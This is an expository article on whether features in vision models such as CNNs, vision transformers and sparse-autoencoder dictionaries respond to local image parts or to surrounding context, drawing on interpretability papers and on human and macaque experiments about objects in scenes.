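# Do Vision Model Features Respond to Local Parts or to Context?

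## Features, hotspots and context in vision models

A vision model is a neural network that takes the pixels of an image and computes an output, such as the name of the main object or the distance to each surface. It also computes thousands of intermediate quantities. Researchers call each of these quantities a feature and its value an activation. A feature usually has a separate activation at each of many positions in the image. The grid of these activations is the feature's activation map, and the region where they are highest is the hotspot.

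The usual way to explain a feature is to run many images through the model, keep the ones with the strongest activations, crop the hotspots and see what the crops have in common. If they all show dog snouts, the feature gets the label "dog snout". Such a label is a concept, a human-readable meaning assigned to the feature. The method takes little work and often succeeds, but it assumes that the pixels inside the crop activated the feature. Everything outside the hotspot is context, including the rest of the dog, and the model may have used any of it. How much context it could have used depends first on the model's architecture.

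### Convolution

A convolutional neural network (CNN) computes its activation maps from small neighbourhoods of each layer's input. Each layer has a set of kernels, which are small grids of weights, often three positions wide. To compute one activation, the layer places a kernel over a neighbourhood, multiplies each input value by the corresponding weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. It then moves the kernel by a fixed step, called the stride, and repeats the calculation until it has covered the whole input. Because the weights stay the same everywhere, the resulting map shows where one pattern occurs. The next layer takes these maps as input, so its activations depend on a larger area of the image.

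How wide is a matter of arithmetic. The receptive field of an activation is the set of all pixels that could affect it, given the architecture. For a network with a single path from input to output, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width as

$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

where $k_l$ is the kernel width and $s_l$ the stride of layer $l$. Three layers of 3-wide kernels reach 7 pixels at stride 1, and 15 pixels if every stride is 2. Real networks go much further. At the last layer the width is 195 pixels in AlexNet, 212 in VGG-16 and 483 in ResNet-50, three standard CNNs from successive generations. A common input size is 224 pixels across, so in ResNet-50 even an activation at the edge of the final map could depend on every pixel of the image.

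A model's architecture determines which pixels could affect an activation (its receptive field), but not which pixels did affect it on a particular image. Pixels near the centre of the field have more routes to the activation than pixels at the edge. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found that the area with real influence, called the effective receptive field, fills only a fraction of the theoretical one. In a CNN, a crop around the hotspot therefore has a fair chance of including most of the pixels that influenced the activation.

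### Patches and attention

Vision transformers have no such bias towards the neighbourhood. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) introduced the design that most later work follows. The model cuts the image into square patches. For example, a 224 by 224 pixel image with 16-pixel patches becomes a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. The model uses a learned matrix to turn each patch's pixels into a vector, called the patch token, and adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. It also includes a class token, which belongs to no patch and whose final state serves as a summary of the whole image.

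Each layer then updates every token by attention. From each token $i$ the layer computes three vectors: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The update for token $i$ is a weighted average of the values of all the tokens:

$$\text{update}_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{D}}\right)$$

Here $D$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. A token whose key matches the query well contributes a lot, wherever it is in the image. The layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel. It adds their combined result to the token's old vector, so the token keeps some information about its own patch. A small network then processes each token separately.

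Because the sum runs over all the tokens, the receptive field of a patch token covers the whole image after a single layer. The architecture therefore allows features to respond to local parts or to context. To see how far information mixes in practice, Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured the average distance over which the attention weights spread. Some heads covered most of the image even in the lowest layers, while others covered only nearby patches, and the distance grew with depth. These distances don't show how much context a given feature uses, because a head can bring in information from distant patches that the feature never uses.

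### What a sparse autoencoder adds

A feature can be a single unit of the network, but single units often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that tries to pull these apart. It rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In the version that Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use, an encoder turns a token's vector $x$ into feature activations $f(x)$, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

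$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ to minimize $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_1$. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes having many active features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

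*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) expands the 768 numbers that represent each token in CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, into 49,152 features. Some SAEs drop the penalty and cap the number of active features instead. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a dictionary of 32,000 features for DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels, and aims for eight active features per token.

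The encoder above works on one token at a time, so a feature's activation at a patch depends only on the transformer's vector for that patch. But that vector may already hold information from anywhere in the image. An SAE can give a cleaner feature than a single unit does, but it can't make the feature more local than the token it comes from.

### Where a feature fires, what causes it and what it means

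Three questions about a feature can have different answers, even though looking at a cropped hotspot seems to answer them all at once: where the feature fires, what in the image causes it to fire, and what it means.

A feature's activation map directly shows where in an image the feature fires. Lim and colleagues use the map as a soft segmentation mask, multiplying each patch by its activation so that, for example, the yellow flowers in a photograph stand out. A feature of the class token has no such map, because the class token has no position in the image.

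Finding what causes a feature to activate takes more work than finding where it activates most strongly. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) describe a CLIP feature they call "Despair". In one image, its activation peaks on a patch of bare floor. They applied attribution, a method that divides an activation among the parts of the input, and it assigned the activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. A crop of the hotspot would show the floor and miss the pills. Attribution is an estimate and can be wrong, but the floor is an unlikely explanation because the feature's other images show frowning faces.

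Correctly identifying what activates a feature in one image doesn't establish the feature's meaning, which has to hold across images. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, report a feature whose hotspots land in seemingly arbitrary places. Attribution picked out three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. Kim et al. named the feature "Three". No single one of those regions would have suggested the name, though it rests on a handful of published examples.

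The choice of images also affects what a feature appears to represent. Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP feature that fires on views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. They searched DINOv2 for a counterpart and found a feature that also fired on Brazilian pictures, but the images that activated it most strongly in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, were of lamps.

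### Two positions

One position is that features detect local parts and that context adds little. On this view, a snout feature fires because of how snouts look, and the crop shows why it fires. Two studies offer decent support. Lim and colleagues compared two pictures of hens in different styles and settings, and the same feature activated on the hen in both. On a larger scale, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested whether activation maps stay in place when the frame of the image moves slightly. In three CLIP models, between 68 and 85 percent of SAE features were classed as stable.

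The other position is that a feature marks how the model has interpreted a region given the whole image. A patch of brown fur might belong to a dog, a bear or a coat, and after several layers of attention, the token at that patch can hold information about which it is. If so, identical pixels can give different activations, and the same experiment by Ro and colleagues found that they do. The experiment used two crops of one image, offset by a single patch, so that most patches appeared in both crops with the same pixels. For the remaining 15 to 32 percent of features, the map over those shared patches tended to move.

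Both halves of that result are ambiguous. The shift changes the position vectors as well as the patches at the border, so a map that moves may reflect the change in position more than the change in scene. A one-patch shift also leaves nearly all the context in place, so a feature that depends on the whole dog would probably look stable.

Fel and colleagues provide more direct evidence that features respond to context. They found features in DINOv2 that fire around a rabbit, a fox or a cat but never on the animal, and that stop firing when the animal is removed. The surrounding pixels alone therefore cannot explain why these features fire.

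An obvious way to test the two positions on a given feature is to show the model the hotspot by itself. If the activation collapses, the first position is wrong about that feature. But if the activation persists, the second position could still be right, because a snout is very good evidence of a dog, and a feature that marks "part of a dog" would also fire on the cropped snout. Telling the two apart requires images in which the local look suggests the wrong interpretation, such as dog-coloured fur on a coat.

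Many features are probably partly local and partly contextual. Han and colleagues describe a "roaring face" feature that responds to an open mouth only when eyes and a nose are also present. The feature is local because everything it needs lies within one face, but contextual because its response to the mouth depends on the other parts. Whether it "depends on context" is therefore partly a matter of how tightly someone crops the image. Changing the background, meaning only what lies outside the object, should not affect this feature, but cropping the image to just the mouth should stop it from activating.

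### Sufficient and necessary regions

Two definitions make the disagreement testable. A region $R$ of an image $I$ is sufficient if showing it alone restores most of the activation, so that $a(R)/a(I)$ is near one. It is necessary if removing it eliminates most of the activation, so that $a(I \setminus R)/a(I)$ is near zero. Here $a(I)$ is the activation on the full image, $a(R)$ is the activation with only $R$ visible, and $a(I \setminus R)$ is the activation with $R$ removed. Whoever runs the test has to choose how near the ratios must be to one and zero, and state that choice.

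Whether a part of an image is necessary for a feature to fire can depend on which activation is measured. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, and we measure the highest activation of a "dog snout" feature anywhere in the image. The feature still fires when only the left snout is visible, so that snout is sufficient. It isn't necessary, because the right snout keeps the maximum high when the left one is covered. The maximum drops only when both are covered. If we instead measure the activation at the left snout's own position, covering that snout may well eliminate it, which would make the left snout necessary.

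The definitions come from work on classifiers, where the output is the probability of a label. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, looked for the smallest region that alone allows a confident classification and the smallest region whose removal prevents one. In a picture of several seals, the region that was enough alone was a small piece of one face with whiskers. A person would struggle to recognise it, yet the classifier was over 90 percent confident. The region that had to be removed was far larger, because it had to cover the evidence for every seal. *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* (2021) makes the same point with a picture of several dogs, any one of which may be enough to keep the label.

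Applied to a hotspot, the two tests can come out in four ways.

| Hotspot alone restores the activation | Removing the hotspot abolishes it | Likely reading | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The crop contains what drives the feature | The only snout in a picture |
| Yes | No | Something else in the image can do the same job | One snout of two |
| No | Yes | The hotspot counts only together with something outside it | A mouth that needs eyes and a nose |
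| No | No | The cause probably lies elsewhere | Floor beside spilled pills |

Both tests must replace the pixels they remove with something. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018) notes that earlier work chose the replacement by rule of thumb, for instance the average colour. The choice can matter a good deal. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) selects a small set of pixels meant to preserve the model's summary of an image, then compares the new summary with the original on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. With the same pixels kept, the average over ten images was 0.740 when the rest of the image was grey and 0.918 when it was blurred. The method had selected the pixels with the blur in place, which favours the blur. But the blur also preserves colours and layout, which are part of the context that a sufficiency test is supposed to remove.

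Reliance on context can vary by layer as well as by feature and model. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports human labels for about 6,600 SAE features from all layers of three vision transformers. Early features mostly detect patterns within a patch. One detector of L-shaped corners fires when the corner fits the patch grid, but not when it falls across several patches. A few layers later, another feature fires on the foreheads of quite different-looking animals, which is hard to do from a patch of fur alone. Han and colleagues saw a similar trend when they checked the first 100 features at each layer of a CLIP model by eye. Features whose hotspots lay away from their apparent causes were scarce before layer 9, and all belonged to the class token. At layer 22, such features made up about 14 percent.

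## What experiments on people show about parts and scenes

Since the 1970s, psychologists have asked whether people recognise an object from its appearance alone or also use the rest of the scene. They developed many of the experimental designs needed to test model features, and argued for decades over what the results meant. In their experiments, a target object takes the place of the hotspot, so context here means everything in the picture outside the target.

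### Objects that don't fit their scene

Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, listed five ways in which an object normally fits its surroundings. A fire hydrant rests on a surface (support) and hides whatever is behind it (interposition). It belongs in some scenes and not others (probability) and in certain places within those scenes (position), and it has a familiar size relative to other objects (size). They made line drawings that broke one, two or three of these relations, for example by showing the hydrant floating, standing in a kitchen, sitting on a mailbox or towering over a building.

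Ninety-six students viewed 247 drawings. On each trial, a student read the name of an object and then saw a scene for 150 milliseconds, which is too short for a second look. A mask of random lines followed, with a dot marking where an object had been. The student had to say whether that object was the named one, which it was on half the trials.

Students missed 45.0 percent of the objects that broke a relation and 24.9 percent of those that broke none. A higher miss rate alone could mean that they had become more reluctant to say yes. Experimenters therefore combine it with the false alarm rate, which is the share of "no" trials on which people wrongly say yes, into a measure of sensitivity:

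$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the hit rate (one minus the miss rate), $F$ is the false alarm rate, and $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Someone who simply says yes more often raises both $H$ and $F$, and $d'$ stays about the same. In this experiment, $d'$ fell from 1.62 for objects that broke no relation to 1.14, 0.78 and 0.54 for objects that broke one, two and three.

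Students might also miss a hydrant on a mailbox because it was further from where they were looking, or harder to pick out from the lines around it. Biederman and colleagues corrected for distance, size and camouflage, and compared each object with the same object in a normal position. Breaking a relation still added 12.6 percentage points to the miss rate, but the effect varied greatly between relations. Letting the background show through an object did no harm, while a wrong size lowered $d'$ to 0.61.

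They also checked whether one odd object made the whole picture harder to read. In some scenes a sofa floated in the street while the target, a hydrant, stood on the pavement as usual. Students detected these normally placed targets, called "innocent bystanders", as well as they did in normal scenes. So when a target was harder to detect, the cause was its relation to its surroundings and not a generally confusing picture.

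### Seeing or guessing

Guessing from the scene could produce the same result. A student who glimpses a kitchen and a vague upright shape might answer no to "fire hydrant" because kitchens don't have them. Biederman and colleagues replied that this strategy should also reduce false alarms when the marked object broke a relation, but false alarms had gone up slightly.

Davenport (2005), in *Context in Object and Scene Perception*, explains a gap that Hollingworth and Henderson (1998) found in this reply. On trials where the right answer was no, people wrongly said yes more often when the name suited the scene, such as "sofa" for a living room rather than a street. Biederman's group had noticed this tendency and accepted that it could be guessing, but they averaged the false alarms for suitable and unsuitable names before calculating $d'$.

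As an invented example, suppose people detect 80 percent of sofas in living rooms and 60 percent in streets, and report a sofa that isn't there on 30 percent of living-room trials and 13 percent of street trials. With the separate false alarm rates, $d'$ is 1.37 for living rooms and 1.38 for streets, so the scene makes almost no difference to sensitivity. With the average false alarm rate of 21.5 percent, $d'$ is 1.63 for living rooms and 1.04 for streets, so averaging creates a large but false context effect.

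Hollingworth and Henderson repeated the experiment and found this pattern. They saw an advantage for objects in suitable scenes when they averaged the false alarms, but not when they kept them separate. They also replaced the yes-or-no question with a choice between two objects. Either both objects suited the scene or neither did, so people couldn't use the scene to guess the answer. The researchers again found no advantage and concluded that people identify objects independently of what they know about scenes.

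The main reply is an experiment by Davenport and Potter (2004). They pasted one prominent object into each of 28 colour photographs and made mismatched versions by exchanging objects between pairs of scenes. For instance, they swapped a zebra on the African plains with a sofa in a living room. Twelve participants saw each picture for 80 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and typed the name of the object. No name appeared beforehand or afterwards, and nobody saw an object or a setting twice. Participants named 82 percent of the objects correctly in suitable settings and 68 percent in unsuitable ones. Objects also affected how well people recognised settings. Another twelve people, who named the setting instead, got 70 percent right when the object suited it and 54 percent when it didn't.

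Someone who saw only the living room and guessed would have typed "sofa" when the picture contained a zebra. Such an error occurred only once in 168 mismatched trials, and the analysis subtracted a correct answer to compensate, so pure guessing explains almost none of the results.

Davenport also criticised the forced choice. A person who saw only something bird-like can pick "chicken" over "pig" without having recognised a chicken, so the test may miss a real difference in perception. And when a scene contained an unsuitable object, that object was always the one tested, which could have taught people to look out for it. These criticisms are reasonable, but they show only that Hollingworth and Henderson might have missed an effect, not that there was one.

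People might still have guessed in a subtler way, by seeing an arctic scene and a white blob and reasoning that the blob was probably an igloo. To test this, Davenport showed sixteen people the object and the scene separately, with a blank of half a second between them. They could still have reasoned from one to the other, but they did about equally well whether the scene suited the object (64 percent named correctly) or didn't (63 percent). Sixteen other people, who saw each object within its scene, named 65 percent when the scene suited the object and 57 percent when it didn't. The thesis concludes that the effect arises during perception and not in later reasoning.

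The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. The combined picture gave an advantage only when it came first in a trial. The advantage disappeared when a picture of coloured noise preceded it, which the perceptual account does not explain. *Putting visual object recognition in context* (Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman, 2019) also reports a conflicting result. People saw the context without the object and then the object without the context, and as little as 25 milliseconds of context improved recognition. Separating object and scene can therefore preserve or remove the advantage, depending on details such as the length of the gap, so it does not reliably test for guessing.

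*Does object view influence the scene consistency effect?* (2015) replicated the naming advantage for objects that suit their scene and extended the method to objects seen from awkward angles. But *Scene Context Impairs Perception of Semantically Congruent Objects* reports the reverse in two online experiments with 300 people. One measured how fast people noticed a change to an object, and the other measured how accurately they told objects apart in a task designed to rule out response bias. In both, people did worse with objects that suited the scene. This matched the paper's prediction, which was based on the theory that the brain responds less to what it expects. Perhaps a suitable scene helps people recognize what an object is but leaves them with less detail about how it looks. That would reconcile the results, though neither experiment tests it.

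For anyone testing a model, the lasting lesson is that a context effect on answers need not be an effect on perception. Davenport suggests that people need less evidence to settle on a likely object than on an unlikely one. Let $x$ be what the eye picks up from the object itself, and assume that pigs and igloos look the same wherever they are. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{pig} \mid x, \text{farm})}{P(\text{igloo} \mid x, \text{farm})} = \frac{P(x \mid \text{pig})}{P(x \mid \text{igloo})} \times \frac{P(\text{pig} \mid \text{farm})}{P(\text{igloo} \mid \text{farm})}$$

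The ratio with $x$ on top measures how much the object looks like a pig. The last ratio measures how common pigs are on farms compared with igloos. Changing the scene can change the answer by changing only the last ratio, while the evidence from the object stays the same.

The same can happen inside a classifier. If a pig is shown on snow, the label may change because another feature responds to the snow, while the snout feature stays as active as before. A changed label is therefore not evidence that the snout feature depends on context. Researchers can check the snout feature directly by reading its activation, whereas experiments on people need indirect controls to work out what produced an answer.

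### How much a crop tells people

Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, approached the problem from the other end and asked how little of a picture people need. They cropped a picture or lowered its resolution, step by step, until more than half of the viewers failed to name the object. The crops just before that point are minimal recognisable images. Recognition turned out to fall off a cliff there, and the size of the drop is the recognition gap:

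$$\text{gap} = p(\text{smallest recognisable crop}) - p(\text{largest unrecognisable crop})$$

where $p$ is the proportion of people who name the object correctly. If 90 percent recognise one crop and 20 percent recognise a slightly smaller one, the gap is 0.7. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* gives the averages as 0.71 for people and 0.14 for computer vision models on the same crops. Ullman's group concluded that people rely on features and processes that the models of the time lacked.

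The comparison is biased, however, because the experimenters selected the crops at the points where people's recognition collapses. A model's recognition might drop just as sharply at some other crop, which these images would not show. The models' figure also varied a lot, by plus or minus 0.24. A later study avoided the selection bias by using an exhaustive machine search to find what it called fragile recognition images, some of which also met the definition of a minimal recognisable image. A fair comparison would select crops separately for people and for the model, by the same procedure.

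The human result matters for labeling features whether or not it applies to models, because a person who names a feature from its hotspots is also doing a recognition task. If recognition can drop by 70 percentage points when a crop shrinks slightly, the label may depend on how large a crop the person sees. A tight crop can look like meaningless texture even when it contains everything required to activate the feature, as with the whiskered fragment of a seal's face that was enough for Dabkowski and Gal's classifier. A slightly larger crop can look clearly like a snout even if the feature responds only to the fur.

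### Adding the context back by degrees

Experiments are more informative when they also test amounts of context between a crop and the full image. In *Learning Scene Gist with Convolutional Neural Networks to Improve Object Recognition* (2018), people who briefly saw small objects named 51.4 percent of them correctly with minimal context and 68.5 percent with the full image. The gain grew roughly with the logarithm of the ratio of context pixels to object pixels. Each doubling of the context therefore added about the same amount, so the context nearest the object helped the most per pixel.

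Zhang and colleagues varied both the amount and the kind of context in ten online experiments with 80 people each. They used 2,259 photographs with targets from 55 categories. A box first showed where the target would appear. The image followed, usually for 200 milliseconds, and the person typed one word. An answer counted as correct if it matched one given by other people who had viewed the full image with no time limit.

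Context helped people much more with small objects than with large ones. When people saw only the contents of the box, they named 14 percent of the smallest objects, which were 16 to 32 pixels across in an image more than 1,000 pixels wide. With the full image, their accuracy was 4.7 times as high, or about 66 percent. They named 67 percent of the largest objects from the box alone, and their accuracy with the full image was only 1.1 times as high.

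Showing an object alone isn't a neutral baseline, because it removes the context and also makes the object easier to separate from its surroundings. Davenport and Potter found that people named 91 percent of objects shown alone on a white background, compared with 82 percent in suitable scenes. Their objects were large and easy to recognise, so context had little to add, and the white background gave each object a clean outline. The lower score in scenes therefore doesn't by itself show that suitable context makes objects harder to name.

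To compare people with machines, Zhang and colleagues built CATNet, a model that runs the whole image and an enlarged view of the target through the same CNN. It then combines the two over several steps, attending to different regions at each. They trained it only on unaltered photographs, then tested it on the altered ones.

| Change to the context | People | CATNet |
|---|---|---|
| Full image instead of the box, smallest objects | 4.7 times as accurate | 2.5 times as accurate |
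| Full image instead of the box, largest objects | 1.1 times as accurate | 1.05 times as accurate |
| Blur | No loss from light blur; benefit gone at a blur width of 32 pixels | Benefit gone only with heavy blur |
| Cut into 4 by 4 pieces and shuffled | Less accurate | No clear loss |
| Cut into 8 by 8 pieces and shuffled | Less accurate | Less accurate |
| Replaced by texture with similar statistics | Slightly worse than no context | Small gain for the smallest objects only |
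| Object pasted into another image of its own category | Helps small objects, but less than the original image | Helps about as much as the original image |
| Object pasted into an image of another category | Worse than no context | Worse than no context |

Context helped people even when it was blurred, so they can't have been relying on its fine detail. Texture with the same low-level statistics as the context didn't help, so a general impression of colours and edges wasn't enough either. People used information between these two levels, such as the rough layout of a recognisable place. A blurred filler in a sufficiency test preserves that layout, so it still contains useful information, at least for people.

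Layout and neighbouring objects seem to affect recognition separately. Bar and Ullman (1996), in *Spatial context in recognition*, found that people recognised objects faster and with fewer errors when the objects were arranged properly. Davenport (2007) found that people named an object more accurately when it appeared next to a related one, whether or not the two suited the background. A test that changes only the background can therefore underestimate how much recognising an object depends on context, because a related object may still be in the image.

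Zhang and colleagues also tested DeepLab, a model that labels every pixel, and YOLO3, an object detector. All the models did worse than people on small objects. CATNet's results correlated fairly well with people's across conditions, at between 0.87 and 0.95. The correlations for YOLO3 were between 0.66 and 0.87, even though its accuracy was between 13 and 26 percent in most of the experiments. A model's results can correlate with people's because some conditions are harder for everyone, so a high correlation is weak evidence that the model uses context the way people do, and no evidence about any particular feature inside it. The accuracy figures aren't strictly comparable, since the models chose from 55 categories and people could type any word.

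### Context in the brain

Brain recordings narrow down where in the process context has its effect, which people's answers alone leave open. *How context changes the neural basis of perception and language* reviews an experiment using degraded objects that people struggled to recognise alone but easily recognised in a scene. Researchers measured activity in the visual cortex, using functional magnetic resonance imaging to locate it and magnetoencephalography to time it. A degraded object in its scene produced activity similar to that produced by a clear object shown alone, even though the picture lacked the clear object's details.

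An obvious worry is that the scene did this by itself. A road might produce some car-like activity even without a car. The experiment therefore compared the response to the combination with the responses to the degraded object and to the scene separately, and adding the two together couldn't account for the result. The same check works for a model feature. If $a(O,S)$ is the activation with the object and scene together, $a(O)$ and $a(S)$ are the activations with only one of them, and $a(\varnothing)$ is the activation on a blank image, the interaction is

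$$a(O,S) - a(O) - a(S) + a(\varnothing)$$

A value near zero means that the object and scene contribute independently. A large positive value means that the feature responds to their combination. With SAE features, however, the interaction can be positive even if the two contributions merely add up, because the encoder sets negative values to zero. Two weak contributions can each fall below that threshold alone but pass it together.

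Objects also help the brain represent scenes. Brandman and Peelen (2023), in *Objects sharpen visual scene representations*, blurred photographs until people had trouble telling indoor scenes from outdoor ones. They trained a classifier on brain activity from clear scenes and tested it on activity from the blurred ones. The classifier did better when the blurred scene contained an object. This sharpening began about 300 milliseconds after the picture appeared, as it does when scenes sharpen objects. This is late for vision, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that a mask shown after 50 or 100 milliseconds weakened the benefit of context but did not harm recognition without context.

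These recordings average over huge numbers of neurons. In *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone (2020) came closer to how one studies a model feature by implanting electrodes among face-selective neurons in two macaques. By the usual standard, these neurons were local face detectors. When the monkeys saw isolated pictures, the neurons responded strongly to faces and weakly to bodies, and only when the picture fell within a small region near the centre of gaze.

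The researchers then kept the monkey's gaze still and moved a large photograph around, so that a different part fell on that small region each time. Plotting the firing rate at each position gives a map of the photograph that closely resembles an activation map. In ordinary photographs, the hotspots were on faces. When something in the scene hid a face, the neurons still fired more where the face should have been than elsewhere in the image. They did the same for people with masks, baskets or paper bags over their heads.

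Some of this could have been a response to a visible bit of neck, or to the object that hid the face. In a sharper test, the same non-face object appeared twice in a photograph, once above a body and once elsewhere. The object's pixels were identical in both places, but the neurons fired more for the one above the body. A crop of that hotspot would have shown an ordinary object, with nothing to explain the response.

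Arcaro and colleagues measured responses to a face, a face-shaped patch of noise, the outline of a face, and an unrelated object, each shown with and without a body below it. The body strengthened the response to everything except the face. The researchers think the response to a clear face was already at its ceiling, so the body could not increase it. This null result is the most useful one for feature testing, because an experimenter who had tested only clear faces would have concluded that bodies don't affect these neurons.

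The researchers rotated headless bodies and moved them around to test whether the neurons simply had an additional region, underneath the face region, that detects bodies. The neurons responded most strongly when the place for the missing head was over the centre of the face region, whichever way up the body was, which is well beyond what a body detector in a fixed position would do. But they also responded when the feet were there, particularly on upside-down bodies, so they may be responding partly to "the end of a body". The evidence comes from only two animals, with between 7 and 15 images in the main comparisons. It was also weaker at an earlier stage of visual processing, where the neurons responded to hidden faces but the effects of masks and of objects above bodies weren't statistically significant.

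*Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* studied objects that happen to look like faces, and found that face cells followed the parts of the object more than the face-like arrangement. This is a reason for caution about saying that these neurons represent the idea of a face. The paper points out that people perceive faces as wholes, and that it is easy to assume the same of any neuron that responds to faces. The finding is compatible with that of Arcaro and colleagues, because a neuron could respond to certain parts, and also to bodies because faces usually sit on them, without tracking whether anyone would see a face. For model features, too, showing an influence of context isn't enough to justify an abstract label. The label "represents the concept of a face" claims much more than Arcaro and colleagues measured, which was that the neurons fire where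 a head should be.

### What carries over to models

The matched controls used with people can be applied to vision models almost unchanged. Placing the same object twice in one photograph keeps the object's pixels fixed and varies only their surroundings. Exchanging objects between pairs of scenes, as Davenport and Potter did, keeps the set of objects and the set of backgrounds the same in both conditions. The equivalent of the bystander test is to edit a part of the image that is irrelevant to the target and check that the feature's activation does not change. If edits lower the activation wherever they are made, the feature may be reacting to unnatural images in general.

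An object pasted into an unsuitable scene should be compared with one pasted into a suitable scene, rather than with an untouched original. People in Zhang and colleagues' experiments benefited less from a suitable scene when the object had been pasted into it, perhaps because of visible edges or a wrong relative size. If unsuitable pastes had been compared with untouched originals, this effect of pasting would have been mistaken for an effect of the scene. The same problem arises when researchers swap backgrounds to test models. Öhlschläger and Võ (2016) avoided pasting in SCEGRAM, a public collection of test images. They photographed 62 real indoor scenes in six conditions, with objects in suitable and unsuitable places, and controlled the images so that simple visual differences wouldn't produce the effects.

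Increasing the context gradually is also worth copying. Comparing only a tight crop with the full image doesn't show how much context is needed to restore the feature's activation. Enlarging the crop in steps shows whether the activation returns with the rest of the snout, the rest of the dog or the field around it. Shuffling the context at each step would then show whether its arrangement matters or only its contents.

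The effect of context also depends on the target. In people, context mattered most for tiny objects, and in macaques it mattered for everything except a clear face. The images that activate a feature most strongly probably include many clear examples, so they are a poor place to look for an effect of context. It makes sense to include images with moderate activations, and to blur or shrink the target until its own pixels are no longer enough to identify it.

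Other parts of these experiments are needed only because people are difficult to measure. Someone who has seen a zebra in a living room will remember it, so each of Davenport and Potter's participants could see only one version of each picture. A model with fixed weights retains nothing from one image to the next, so the experimenter can run every version through it. Expectations can also shift a person's criterion for answering yes or no, but an activation has no such criterion unless someone sets a threshold for counting the feature as on.

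Human timing doesn't correspond to model layers either. Masks and brief exposures limit how long a brain can process a picture, whereas a standard vision transformer always runs the same number of layers. An effect that takes 300 milliseconds to appear in the visual cortex therefore doesn't indicate which layer to examine. The human accuracy figures also don't set a target for individual features, because they reflect everything a person does between seeing the picture and typing a word. A model could show the same gain from context even if many of its features respond only to local parts, provided that later layers combine them.

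## Cropping the hotspot and running the model again

People usually crop a hotspot to look at it and name the feature. They can also run the model on the crop to measure how much of the activation remains without the rest of the image. Several labelling methods run the model on crops, but they use the results to choose which crops to display and don't check whether a crop activates the feature as strongly as the full image did.

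### From hotspots to labels

To name a feature from crops, a researcher ranks images by activation, cuts out the region of each top image where activation exceeds a threshold, and names what the crops share. Ranking requires reducing each image's activation map to one number, and the choice of number can give the same feature quite different example images. Lim and colleagues count the patches on which the feature is active, which favours close-ups where the object fills the frame. Ranking by the single highest activation would let in images where the object is tiny.

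Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the naming for CNNs. For each unit $k$ they find the threshold $T_k$ that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all positions in the dataset. They enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and mark the pixels above $T_k$. The images come from Broden, a collection in which objects, parts and materials have outlines, while labels for textures and scenes cover the whole image. The unit gets the label of the concept whose labelled regions best match the marked pixels:

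$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here $M_k(x)$ is the marked region in image $x$ and $L_c(x)$ is the labelled region for concept $c$. A score above 0.04 counts as a match. This is a low bar, because two equally large regions need to share just under 8 percent of their area. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of matches but not the ranking of the networks.

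Raters also judged whether each label described most of a unit's 15 top image regions. Among the units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71 percent of the labels at AlexNet's last convolutional layer and 37 percent at its first. They accepted 91 and 82 percent of the labels written by people. Broden has few words for simple patterns, which explains part of the gap at the first layer.

This procedure finds where a unit fires, but it never runs the network on the marked region alone. In one case, the method labeled a unit "crosswalk" and a person labeled it "horizontal lines". Both labels fit the hotspot, so overlap scores can't show whether the unit responds to the stripes alone or also needs the road around them.

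*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduces ACE, a method that runs a network on image regions in isolation. ACE takes 50 images of one class and cuts each at three scales, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. It runs Inception-V3, a CNN, on every segment separately and groups the segments that produce similar activations. Each group is a candidate concept, such as the wheels of police vans. People who saw six segments could pick the one from a different group 99 percent of the time. They agreed less about what to call the groups. On average, 56 percent chose the most common word or a synonym. For one group, 19 people answered "human" or "person" and 8 answered "face" or "head", so people can see that crops belong together and still disagree about how much of the object the label should cover.

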